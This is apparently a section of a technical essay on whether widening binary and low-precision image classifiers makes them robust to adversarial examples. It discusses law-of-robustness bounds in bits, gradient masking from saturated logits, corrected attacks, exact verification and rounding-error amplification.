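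A low-precision network needs no grid. With p weights of b bits, N is at most 2ᵖᵇ and ln N is at most pb · ln 2, so L is at least of the order of

√(nd/(pb · ln 2))

This substitution is an illustration and does not appear in Bubeck and Sellke's paper. The lower bound depends on the number of weights and the bits per weight only through their product, the total number of bits. Going from 32 bits per weight to 1 at the same width raises the bound by a factor of at most √32, or about 5.7. The increase can be no larger because many 32-bit settings give the same or nearly the same function, so a full-precision network can represent fewer meaningfully different functions than its number of bits would allow. Making the hidden layers about 5.7 times wider restores the original number of bits.

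This formula shows only how the lower bound scales. In Bubeck and Sellke's explicit version for finite lists, the exponent contains a factor of 10,000, which makes the proven bound at least a hundred times smaller than the formula's value. For a binary network with 1.56 million weights and an nd of 10 million, the formula gives about 3 and the proven bound is at most 0.03. Any function that separates nearby points with opposite labels is already steeper than 0.03.

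### How the bits compare on MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke tried to attach numbers to their law, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which fill only a small part of the space of all possible 784-pixel pictures, so the relevant d is probably well below 784. Taking d as 15 to 150, they estimate nd at 10⁶ to 10⁷. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiment, robust accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and kept improving up to about 3 × 10⁶. The estimate roughly matches this range, and does so much better than the classical rule of one parameter per example would. By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the networks that researchers had trained robustly by 2021.

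The bit version allows a similar comparison for Panda and colleagues' two sizes of fully connected MNIST network. The lower bounds in this table leave out all constants.

| Network | Bit budget | Lower bound on L if nd = 10⁶ | Lower bound on L if nd = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow binary | 1.6 million | 0.96 | 3.0 |
| Narrow full precision | 50 million | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Wide binary | 118 million | 0.11 | 0.35 |
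| Wide full precision | 3.8 billion | 0.02 | 0.06 |

If the data are scaled so that typical points lie about 1 apart, any network that fits opposite labels has a Lipschitz constant of around 1 or more, so lower bounds below 1 have no effect. Only the narrow binary network could be short of bits, and only if nd is near the top of its range. This fits a result from Panda and colleagues, that the binary network was less robust than the full-precision one at the narrow width but not at the wide one. It does not explain why the wide binary network was more robust than the wide full-precision one, since both have more than enough bits.

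The networks of Galloway and colleagues probably span the critical range. They are convolutional, and each filter counts only once however many positions it covers, because its weights are shared. If the filters are 5 pixels square, a hidden layer with 128 channels on each side has about 0.4 million weights. That is the narrowest network, with 64 kernels in its first layer. In the widest network the same layer would have 512 channels on each side and 6.6 million weights. A binary layer would thus go from 0.4 to 6.6 million bits as it widened, whereas at full precision even the narrow one would have 13 million. (The full-precision first layer adds a little to each total.)

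This may explain why width helped their scaled binary networks much more than their full-precision ones. Doubling the width halves the lower bound at any precision, but this matters only while the network has too few bits, and a full-precision network has enough at a much smaller width. Under the law, however, binary weights have no advantage of their own, because the bound is the same for any two networks with the same number of bits.

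### Networks whose output jumps

This argument has a gap for binary networks, because a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is useless when the constant is infinite. The sign function jumps, so in a network with binary activations, an arbitrarily small change in the input can change the output by a fixed amount.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, closed this gap in March 2026. They replace the Lipschitz constant with a quantity they call class stability, the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point that the network puts in a different class. This depends only on the decisions and not on the scores behind them. They point out that multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the Lipschitz constant but not a single decision. The multiplier in a scaled binary network can have exactly this effect, so a smaller L would not prove that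 such a network was harder to fool.

Their theorem applies to a finite class of N classifiers, under isoperimetry and some mild technical conditions. Take a classifier whose training error is lower, by a fixed margin, than the best true error rate that anything in the class can achieve. When d is large, its class stability is at most of the order of

√(ln N/(nd))

This result inverts the earlier one, giving an upper limit on robustness instead of a lower limit on steepness. Von Berg and colleagues name quantised networks among the models it covers. For a binary network with p weights, ln N is at most p · ln 2, so the limit on its average distance to the decision boundary is up to 5.7 times lower than for a 32-bit network of the same shape. Combining a good fit with high stability still requires ln N of the order of nd.

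They also measured how stability changes with width. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, until each got at least 99% of its training images right. Some of the MNIST networks had step activations, which output one of two values, like the activations of a binary network. For each test image, they ran several attacks and recorded the smallest change that altered the network's decision.

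Stability generally rose with width in both the step networks and the ordinary ones, then levelled off in the ordinary ones. Von Berg and colleagues expect a plateau because even in the best possible classifier, inputs are only a finite distance from the boundary, and moving the boundary further from one class brings it closer to another. But their CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, far from the best possible, so they have to argue that the networks approached the best that this architecture can do. The measurement may also have contributed to the plateau, because they recorded the distance as 2 whenever no attack succeeded within that distance, which happened mostly in the largest networks.

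Two of their other results show that training time and data variance can easily hide the effect of width. In the eight-layer MNIST networks, stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks had needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% and the widest only two, and longer training tends to push the boundary away from the data. When every network trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width throughout. The researchers also trained networks on artificial Gaussian data and increased its variance, which weakens isoperimetry. Stability rose with width and levelled off when the variance was low, but fell again in the widest networks when the variance was high.

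The step networks are the closest to binary networks in these experiments, but only their activations were restricted, and the experiments didn't use adversarial training. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, since a better attack might find a closer point. The attacks named, DeepFool and a Euclidean form of PGD, both follow gradients, which are zero or approximate in a network of step functions. The measured stability of the step networks could therefore be too high.

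### Whether precision can replace width

If only the number of bits matters, a few very precise weights should do as well as many coarse ones. As an extreme example, Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter, which acts as an index into an enormous list of functions. Setting it to the right whole number selects a function that fits at least three quarters of the randomly labelled points, with a Lipschitz constant that grows only like d^1.5. The number of points, n, can grow exponentially with d, and with p = 1 the lower bound √(nd/p) then grows exponentially too. The example therefore violates the law, which is why the theorem limits the size of the parameters.

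The example is still consistent with robust fitting taking many bits, because its single parameter can be as large as 2 to the power 2ᵈ, which takes about 2ᵈ bits to write down. For d = 20, that is about a million bits for at most some 10,000 data points. Bubeck and Sellke mention a smaller version that needs a list of about n · 2ⁿ functions, but specifying one function from that list still takes slightly more than one bit per data point. The network is a mathematical curiosity with an activation function that they cannot write down explicitly, but it shows that the number of parameters alone does not limit robustness.

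This trick fails in a two-layer network. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves that a network with m hidden neurons has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor, however large or precise its weights are. This nearly matches the bound Bubeck and colleagues had conjectured. The result holds for any continuous activation made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

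Shmalo's proof uses the places where the function bends. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and slopes on the other, so it puts a crease in the function along that hyperplane. Unless another neuron bends along the same hyperplane, nothing cancels the change in slope at a typical point on the crease. If the whole function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope lies between −L and L on both sides of the crease and can change by at most 2L. A neuron with huge weights must therefore make the function steep unless another neuron cancels its bend. Either way, the huge weights add no new smooth functions. The number of distinguishable smooth functions thus depends on the number of neurons, and the union bound applies as before.

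So in a shallow network, more precision helps only up to a limit, beyond which only width helps. The result also weakens the argument that a wide binary network can use duplicate neurons to imitate finer weights. In a second version of the theorem, Shmalo replaces m with the number of distinct creases. Identical neurons share a crease, which is counted once, so copying neurons cannot lower this bound.

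Neither version covers binary activations, because the sign function is not continuous. The theorem does cover networks with binary weights and ReLU activations, but the bit-counting bound does too, so the higher of the two bounds applies.

### Necessary but not sufficient

These theorems all rule out robust solutions in networks that are too small, but none shows that a larger network will be robust. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) state in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that having many parameters is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

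Without assuming isoperimetry, Wu and colleagues can prove only that L is at least of the order of √(n/p), with no factor of d. The requirement for MNIST then drops from between 1.4 and 14 million bits to about 87,000. Every network in the table would have enough capacity to meet this weaker bound, and even Panda and colleagues' narrow binary network has far more than 87,000 bits. Wu and colleagues suggest that p ≈ n may be enough, because a model with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. That is 20 parameters per image, although each image has 3,072 values. But the effective dimension of such images may be close to 20, in which case the example would also fit Bubeck and Sellke's bound, so it does not decide between the two.

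The same paper also gives a lower bound on L that holds however much capacity the network has. If n points lie in a bounded d-dimensional space, some must be close together, and fitting their noisy labels requires L to be at least on the order of n^(1/d). For MNIST this is about 2 even with an effective dimension of 15, so the bound hardly matters there, but it would matter for very large datasets of low dimension.

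The choice of distance is another weak point. Most of the experiments on binary networks limit the change to each pixel, whereas the main theorems use Euclidean distance. An attacker who may change each of 784 pixels by 0.3 can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. To guarantee that such a change can't flip the sign of an output of ±1, the network would need a Lipschitz constant below 0.12, in pixel units. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version of their law holds when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, but they did not prove it.

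*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) has a theorem for that distance, but the theorem is not useful for plain binary networks. It limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron to B and divides n by (2B)² for every layer. A binary neuron with 600 inputs has B = 600, so a single layer divides n by 1.44 million. With the 60,000 images of MNIST, the lower bound is far below 1. A small multiplier on the weights would reduce B, but the theorem also requires activations that do not jump.

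The law also concerns the fit to the training data, while adversarial accuracy is a result on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved part of it, and their result is not encouraging for large networks that fit everything. Let σ² be the noise level, R the training error on clean inputs and ρ the Euclidean distance an attacker may move an input. The average loss on attacked test inputs then exceeds the loss on attacked training inputs by at least

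σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

The gap arises because a smooth network that fits its training labels also fits them under small attacks, but no network can get below the noise level on new data. If σ² is 0.04, R is zero and Lρ is 0.1, the attacked training loss is at most 0.01, so the gap is at least 0.03. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had a large gap of this kind.

The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would prevent such fitting, and that experiments have confirmed that early stopping helps in adversarial training. A small binary network that never fits the wrong labels in its training set could in principle be robust with far fewer than nd bits.

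Finally, training may not find a robust solution even if one exists. Shmalo trained two-layer networks of 24, 96 and 384 neurons on 192 randomly labelled points, with a penalty that favoured smooth solutions. From the narrowest network to the widest, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, √(n/m), fell by a factor of four, from 2.83 to 0.71, but the measured constant fell by only about 14%, from 5.52 to 4.75. Those networks had real-valued weights that training could adjust freely. Training can change a binary network's weights only by flipping their signs, and none of these theorems takes that difficulty into account.

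## The objection that the measured robustness is gradient masking

The theorems limit what a network of a given size can represent. Whether real binary networks become more robust as they widen has to be measured, and most of the measurements used FGSM, which relies on the network's gradient to find adversarial inputs. If widening a network also makes its gradient a less reliable guide for the attack, its accuracy under attack rises even though the adversarial inputs still exist.

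### How large logits hide the gradient

A classifier converts its logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the correct logit is p − 1, and its derivative with respect to each wrong logit is the probability assigned to that class. Gupta and Ajanthan call these derivatives the error signal. To find the gradient at a pixel, the attacker's software multiplies each derivative by the rate at which its logit changes with the pixel, then adds the products.

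Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit exceeds the other by g. The wrong class then has probability 1/(1 + exp(g)), which is also the size of the error signal. This is about 0.007 when g is 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when g is 20.

A small error signal does not weaken FGSM, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, but rounding can turn a small signal into zero. Just below 1, single-precision numbers lie about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer stores 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ as exactly 1, and the error signal p − 1 becomes exactly 0. A two-class network with a single output has no other error signal, so the gradient is zero at every pixel and FGSM returns the original image. A correct classification of that unchanged image is then wrongly counted as robustness.

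With several logits, the failure can be partial. Single precision can store very small numbers, so the gradient terms for the wrong classes may remain nonzero after the term for the correct class has become zero. FGSM then changes the input to raise the wrong logits but not to lower the correct one, which weakens the attack without disabling it. The remaining terms also become zero once the logit gap reaches about 100.

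Binary networks reach such gaps easily because every weight has magnitude 1. If an output neuron's inputs and weights are all ±1 and 60% of the products are +1, the sum is 60 − 40 = 20 with 100 inputs and 80 with 400.

Width can therefore raise measured robustness without moving the decision boundary. If we replace every neuron in the last hidden layer of a binary-weight network with four identical copies, each with the original's outgoing weights, every logit becomes four times as large, ignoring biases. The classes keep the same order for every input, so the same adversarial inputs exist. But a gap of 5 between logits becomes a gap of 20, and FGSM may no longer find any of those inputs. Training could undo this in a full-precision network by shrinking the weights, but binary weights can't shrink without a multiplier.

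Galloway and colleagues found signs of this in their own networks. With 64 kernels in the first layer, the logits of the plain binary network were about four times as large as those of the scaled binary or full-precision network. They compare the effect to defensive distillation, which divides a network's logits by a large number during training and then removes the division, leaving the logits far too large. They give the comparison for only one width, so they did not measure the growth with width, which follows from the arithmetic.

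### Galloway and colleagues' other attacks

A transfer attack does not use the target's gradient, so gradient masking cannot stop it. Galloway and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.3 to attack a substitute, a small network with 200 hidden units. This table compares the results with those of white-box FGSM at the same ε, for networks without adversarial training.

| Network | Attack | 64 kernels | 128 kernels | 256 kernels |
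|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | White-box | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| Full precision | Transferred | 79% | 78% | 73% |
| Binary | White-box | 59% | 70% | 78% |
| Binary | Transferred | 46% | 55% | 39% |
| Scaled binary | White-box | 15% | 11% | 16% |
| Scaled binary | Transferred | 51% | 56% | 54% |

An attacker who knows all the weights should do at least as well as one who knows none of them. This holds for the full-precision and scaled binary networks, but the plain binary networks show the reverse. The widest one keeps 78% accuracy against the attacker who knows everything and 39% against the one who knows almost nothing, so its true robustness at ε = 0.3 can be no higher than 39%. White-box accuracy rises by 19 points from the narrowest network to the widest, but accuracy under the transfer attack, which doesn't use the target's gradient, rises and then falls. The apparent benefit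 of width under FGSM was therefore largely gradient masking for plain binary networks.

Galloway and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 100 steps, aiming at a specific wrong class each time, and reduced all but two of their full-precision networks to zero accuracy. The plain binary networks kept 7%, 7%, 12% and 22% accuracy as the first layer grew from 32 to 256 kernels. This increase does not clearly show another benefit of width, because an attack with no limit on distance can always succeed, if necessary by turning the image into a picture of another digit. Any accuracy above zero therefore means that the search failed.

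The same problem affects the stochastic networks, which are scaled binary networks that draw one layer's weights at random on every run. A latent weight of 0.5, for example, becomes +1 with a probability of 75% and −1 otherwise. Each step of an attack therefore runs against a slightly different network. Accuracy fell as these networks got wider, from 71% to 57% to 46%, plausibly because the random draws average out. The random part of a sum of n such terms grows like √n, while the sum can grow like n, so a wide layer behaves more predictably and gives the attacker a steadier gradient.

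This counts against the idea that width by itself brings robustness, but it doesn't show that wide stochastic networks are easier to fool, because the attacker's average L2 change also rose from 1.9 to 3.5 as accuracy fell. When the attack ran for 1,000 steps instead of 100, the narrowest stochastic network's accuracy fell from 71% to 38%, so much of its robustness at 100 steps came from stopping the attack too early.

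Gradients can also vanish for reasons other than large logits. In a toy experiment, Galloway and colleagues trained a small network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. Only the middle of its three hidden layers was binary. The network learned a reasonable decision boundary, but its derivative with respect to an input had sharp edges and peaks. When they doubled the number of hidden units, the network could still compute AND, but the derivative almost vanished, leaving two regions where it gave poor information about direction. This is a single tiny example, but it shows that extra capacity can make a network harder to attack using gradients even when the correct decision boundary stays the same.

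### Rescaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan tested the objection on larger networks and colour images. They trained three versions each of two common image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The last column gives the result of their corrected attack, using whichever of its two variants was less successful.

| Network | Version | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Corrected PGD, 1 start |
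|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.04% |
| VGG-16 | Full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.02% |

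Under ordinary PGD, the fully binary VGG-16 appears unusually robust for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its accuracy is 59.26% after 20 random starts, while that of its full-precision counterpart falls to 0%.

To test whether the measured robustness was real, Gupta and Ajanthan ran three standard checks for gradient masking on ResNet-18. Two showed signs of masking. Adding attack steps should lower accuracy but did not, and adversarial examples transferred from a full-precision network worked better than a white-box attack, though they should be weaker. The third check, raising ε, showed no sign of masking, which they attributed to the random step at the start of PGD. A network can therefore pass one of these checks and still mask its gradients.

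The correction multiplies all the logits by a positive constant β before the softmax. This preserves their order, so the network's predictions don't change, but the attacker gets a better gradient. With β = 0.1, a gap of 20 between logits becomes 2, and the error signal rises from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.12.

A very small β, however, weakens the attack. It makes all classes almost equally probable, so the gradient points towards all the wrong classes at once instead of the nearest one. When Gupta and Ajanthan used β = 0.1 on an adversarially trained full-precision network, accuracy under PGD rose from 48.73% to 61.27%. They therefore propose two ways of choosing β.

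One uses the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each pixel. Its singular values measure how strongly the network stretches small changes in different directions. Gupta and Ajanthan set β to 1 divided by their average, so that the average stretch becomes 1. In the full version of the paper they report an average of 35.3 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and 8.1 for the full-precision one. A value of 35.3 gives a β of about 0.03, which shrinks a gap of 20 to about 0.6. They then make sure that the probability of the correct class stays at least ρ below 1, which is certain if

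β < ln((d − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ) / γ

where d is the number of classes and γ is the difference between the highest and lowest logits. With ten classes, ρ = 0.01 and γ = 20, β must be below 0.34.

Their other method chooses β separately for each image. It tries 100 values and keeps the one for which the second derivatives of the loss, taken together, are largest. These derivatives measure how fast the gradient changes with the input. They shrink to zero if β is either so small that the logits hardly matter or so large that the softmax saturates, so the best value lies in between.

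Either method would correct for the four-copies trick. Copying makes the logits and the Jacobian four times as large, so the chosen β is a quarter as large, and the attacker gets the gradient of the narrow network.

With this correction, PGD reduced all five CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights to 0.00% accuracy. On the harder CIFAR-100, no network with binary weights kept more than 2.73%. The fully binary VGG-16 fell from 78.01% to 0.02% or less. Changing the step size of ordinary PGD did not have this effect, as expected, since no step size helps when the gradient is zero. Attacks that avoid the saturated softmax by other means gave nearly the same results. A version of PGD with a loss designed not to saturate left the fully binary VGG-16 with 0.38% accuracy.

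One of Gupta and Ajanthan's diagnostic measurements supports the rounding explanation, but only for networks with binary weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if no entry of the gradient is zero, the vector of the gradient's signs has a length of √3,072, or about 55.4. They found that length for full precision, but an average of only 43.9 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights. If the gradient vanishes for whole images at a time, it vanished for about a fifth of them, which is close to the 18% accuracy left after 20 starts. The fully binary ResNet-18 had the full length, so its gradients had not vanished but pointed in poor directions, which could happen if only the term for the correct class were lost.

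Binary networks do not always mask gradients. Ordinary PGD was enough to reduce the accuracy of the fully binary versions of two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to below 1%. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and include multipliers in each layer, and Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary attacks succeeded completely against those networks. Their results show that masking can account for a very large apparent gain in robustness, but they did not vary width, so the results do not show how much of the gain from widening is due to masking.

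### Rounded activations

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared weight rounding with activation rounding under five attacks. Two of them, SPSA and ZOO, don't use the network's gradients. SPSA estimates the slope from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points, and ZOO estimates it by slightly changing one pixel at a time. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10.

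| Attack | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% |
| Repeated FGSM | 7% | 7% | 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% |

The fully binary network seems to keep 66% accuracy under repeated FGSM, but SPSA, with the same limit on each pixel, reduces it to 16%. An attacker who estimates the slope from outputs does far better than one who has the weights, which again suggests masking. However, avoiding gradients does not by itself make an attack a reliable check. ZOO fails because its tiny change to a pixel usually crosses no rounding threshold, so the estimated slope is zero, and when the change does cross one, the estimate is enormous.

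Binary weights alone gave no apparent robustness in Bernhard and colleagues' experiments, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan measured 27% and 47% for such networks under PGD. The last layer probably explains the difference. Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary, while Bernhard and colleagues left the last one at full precision and found that the logits varied about as much as in the full-precision network. Without inflated logits, the softmax is not especially likely to saturate. The masking in Bernhard and colleagues' fully binary network must then come mainly from its step functions.

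In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) avoided gradients by writing the attack as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver finds the pixel changes within ε that maximise the lead of a chosen wrong class.

For networks too large for this, Khalil and colleagues designed a faster method called IProp. It works out which activations in the last hidden layer would favour the wrong class, searches for activations in the previous layer that would produce some of them, and continues backwards to the pixels. On fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, IProp succeeded on more test images than repeated FGSM for nearly every network and ε. Their FGSM followed the gradient of the difference between two logits, not of the softmax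 loss, so saturation can't explain its failures. The likely cause is the straight-through estimator. When they varied one pixel and plotted the outputs of a small binary network beside those of the smooth network that the estimator assumes, the two behaved quite differently.

Gradients are still useful for attacking networks with step functions. Gupta and Ajanthan later ran their corrected PGD on an MNIST network of the same kind, with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and it changed more classifications than IProp did.

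### Networks trained on PGD inputs

The most striking failures all involve networks without adversarial training. The objection is weaker against the scaled binary networks that Galloway and colleagues trained on PGD inputs, which are the main evidence that extra capacity helps.

Gupta and Ajanthan also attacked ResNet-18 networks that they had trained on PGD inputs. Their best corrected attack left the full-precision network with 47.2% accuracy, and three versions with binary weights but non-binary activations with 39.3%, 42.1% and 40.7%. The correction lowered the binary versions' accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.0 points compared with ordinary PGD. Adversarial training probably prevents saturation by itself, because training on attacked images keeps the network's predictions from becoming so confident. The average error signal was 0.23 in an adversarially trained network, compared with less than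 0.01 in networks trained without it.

Galloway and colleagues' transfer test gives a similar result for different widths. They trained the networks for this test on 20-step PGD inputs, and the attack was again FGSM at ε = 0.3 on a substitute model.

| Network | 64 kernels | 128 kernels | 256 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Scaled binary | 94.7% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

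Both kinds of network improve with width, and the gap between them narrows from 1.1 points to 0.8 and then 0.3. Gradient masking can't produce this pattern, because the attacker never uses the target's gradient, so masking doesn't explain all of the capacity effect. But this test can confirm only a small part of the effect. The transferred inputs are weak, since even undefended full-precision networks kept 73% to 79% accuracy against them, and the narrowing of 0.8 points is not much larger than the margins of error, which are up to 0.4 points on each score. The gap narrowed by more than 13 points under white-box FGSM, and the transfer test neither confirms nor refutes most of that.

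### Exact verification

Gradient masking does not affect a verifier, which either finds an adversarial input within ε of a given image or proves that none exists. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a way to do this for binary networks by translating the whole network into a formula of true-or-false variables. Each neuron becomes a counting rule, such as "on if at least 40 of these inputs are on". A logic solver then looks for values that obey every rule, keep the input within ε of the image and make the network give a wrong answer.

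Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a much faster solver and verified convolutional networks with binary activations that had been adversarially trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, one network trained with the usual straight-through gradient kept 22.79% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, about twice its true robust accuracy of 11.13%. They then replaced the straight-through gradient with a smoother one and tuned its steepness during training to make the attack as strong as possible. This raised the true robust accuracy to 20.08%, with 24.69% under PGD. The choice of substitute gradient therefore affects both how robust the network becomes in training and how robust it appears when attacked.

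They verified networks of two sizes in each setting. The small network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, and the large one has four with 32 to 64 channels, plus bigger fully connected layers. They compared these with results from Xiao and colleagues (2019) for full-precision networks of the same shapes. Xiao and colleagues' solver timed out on some images, so the ranges below come from counting those images first as failures and then as successes.

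| Data and ε | Small binary | Large binary | Small full precision | Large full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.3% | 91.7% | 94.3–94.4% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.4% | 77.6% | 80.7–81.7% | 59.6–83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.1% | 30.5% | 45.9–47.8% | 41.4–51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.9% | 22.6% | 20.3–22.7% | 19.8–25.2% |

The larger binary network is more robust in every row, and no weakness in an attack can explain that. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 it gains 11.2 points, more than the 7.2 points measured with PGD. The full-precision network gains at most 3.0 points.

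This is better evidence for capacity than any FGSM score, but size was not the only difference. During the last ten epochs, the large binary networks also trained on adversarial inputs that the verifier had found where PGD failed. Without these inputs, the large network reached 72.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 20.1% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, so the gains over the small network shrink to 6.1 and 1.2 points. The 6.1-point gain removes 18% of the small binary network's errors, hardly more than the 16% that full precision might have removed. The large networks are also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate width. In addition, 85% to 98% of the weights in these networks are zero, so they are not strictly binary.

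Without adversarial training, extra capacity did not improve robustness on CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard checked 40 images on each of two networks, one larger than the other. Neither network was robust on any of the images, although the larger one was more accurate on clean images.

Verification time grows steeply with network size. Khalil and colleagues' exact solver took an average of 27 seconds per image for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.01. With 200 neurons per layer it took 777 seconds, 29 times as long, although the number of weights only slightly more than doubled. For MNIST networks trained without adversarial training, Jia and Rinard's solver needed about 0.002 seconds per image on the small network but did not finish within an hour on 70% of the images with the large one.

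Jia and Rinard brought the verification time for the large network under a second by adding a training penalty that keeps the number in each counting rule low. In the adversarially trained MNIST network, the average number fell from 148 to under 3. A neuron with a low number is easy to reason about because a few inputs settle its output. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy, from 53.9% to 35.2% on CIFAR-10 at its strongest setting, and they suggest that it may work by restricting the network's capacity. The large networks they could verify may therefore use much less of their capacity than their size implies.

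More recent work has not removed this obstacle. In *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. For changes of up to 0.75 on the 0 to 255 scale, the solver determined whether the network was robust on only 29 of 100 images. Their own method solves an easier problem whose solution can still prove robustness. It is several times faster on average, but it proved only nine images robust in that test. The usual ε of 0.3 for MNIST is about 77 on the same scale, roughly a hundred times larger than the changes tested, and Panda and colleagues' wide network is about twelve times as wide as the one tested.

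## The view that rounding error, not lack of capacity, is the weakness

Lin and colleagues trace the weakness of low-precision networks to the rounding of activations. If they are right, these networks need a way to keep small disturbances from growing, and extra neurons help only to the extent that they provide one.

### Disturbances that grow from layer to layer

Lin and colleagues rounded the activations, but not the weights, of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, VGG-16 and WRN-28-10. The latter is a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. On clean images, neither lost much accuracy until its activations were down to about four bits. Under FGSM with ε = 8, rounding to five bits already lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 25.3 points and WRN-28-10's by 9.2 points.

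The researchers fed 128 clean images and their attacked versions to WRN-28-10 to see how rounding did this damage. They measured the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked activations after the first convolutional layer, relative to the size of the clean activations. Three-bit rounding reduced this distance when ε was small but increased it once ε exceeded 3. In VGG-16 the distance also grew from layer to layer, and it grew more with fewer bits. A tiny disturbance to the pixels can therefore become large enough in the deeper layers for rounding to make it worse. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on small devices, gives much the same explanation for those models' weakness.

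The wider network lost less accuracy, but that does not show that width protected it. WRN-28-10 is also deeper than VGG-16 and has shortcut connections, which add each block's input to its output. Such differences in design can greatly change how much a network amplifies noise, even when width stays the same. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, added random noise throughout a network and measured its amplification, the relative change in the logits per unit of relative noise. With 32 neurons per layer, the square of the amplification grew by about 2 per layer in a plain network, but by only about 0.2 per layer in a network that had shortcuts and scaled down what each layer added.

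### What rounding does to a small shift

A short calculation shows where the extra distance comes from. Let D be the rounding step, and suppose an attack raises a value by s, which is less than D. If the value is equally likely to lie anywhere within its step, the probability that it crosses the next threshold is s/D. The rounded value then jumps by D. Otherwise it stays where it was. The average change is

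(s/D) · D = s

so rounding leaves the average shift as it was. But the average squared change is (s/D) · D² = sD, which makes the root-mean-square change

√(sD)

and this is always larger than s. Take pixels on the 0 to 255 scale, with D = 64 and s = 8. One value in eight jumps by 64 and the other seven do not move. The average change is still 8, but the root-mean-square change is √512, or about 22.6.

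Fewer bits mean a larger D and so a larger root-mean-square change, which agrees with the measurements in VGG-16. The calculation predicts that rounding enlarges every shift smaller than D, and the smallest ones by the largest factor, but Lin and colleagues found that it shrank small disturbances. This is probably because activations are not spread evenly within their steps. The network's activation function turns all negative values into 0, and a value at 0 has to rise by half a step before it rounds to anything else.

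The calculation also suggests some caution about Euclidean distance, because it does not distinguish scattered jumps from a coordinated shift, and a neuron in the next layer responds to them very differently.

### Why width averages out the noise

Suppose a neuron in the next layer has n inputs and weights of ±1, and the attacker shifts every input by s in the direction that raises the neuron's sum, as in the one-neuron calculation. The average changes add up to ns. Around its average, each rounded change varies with a standard deviation of √(sD − s²). If the inputs cross their thresholds independently, these variations partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of

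√n · √(sD − s²)

With D = 64 and s = 8, this is about 21.2 · √n.

| Inputs n | Attacker's push | Rounding noise | Noise as a share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 106 | 53% |
| 100 | 800 | 212 | 26% |
| 400 | 3,200 | 423 | 13% |
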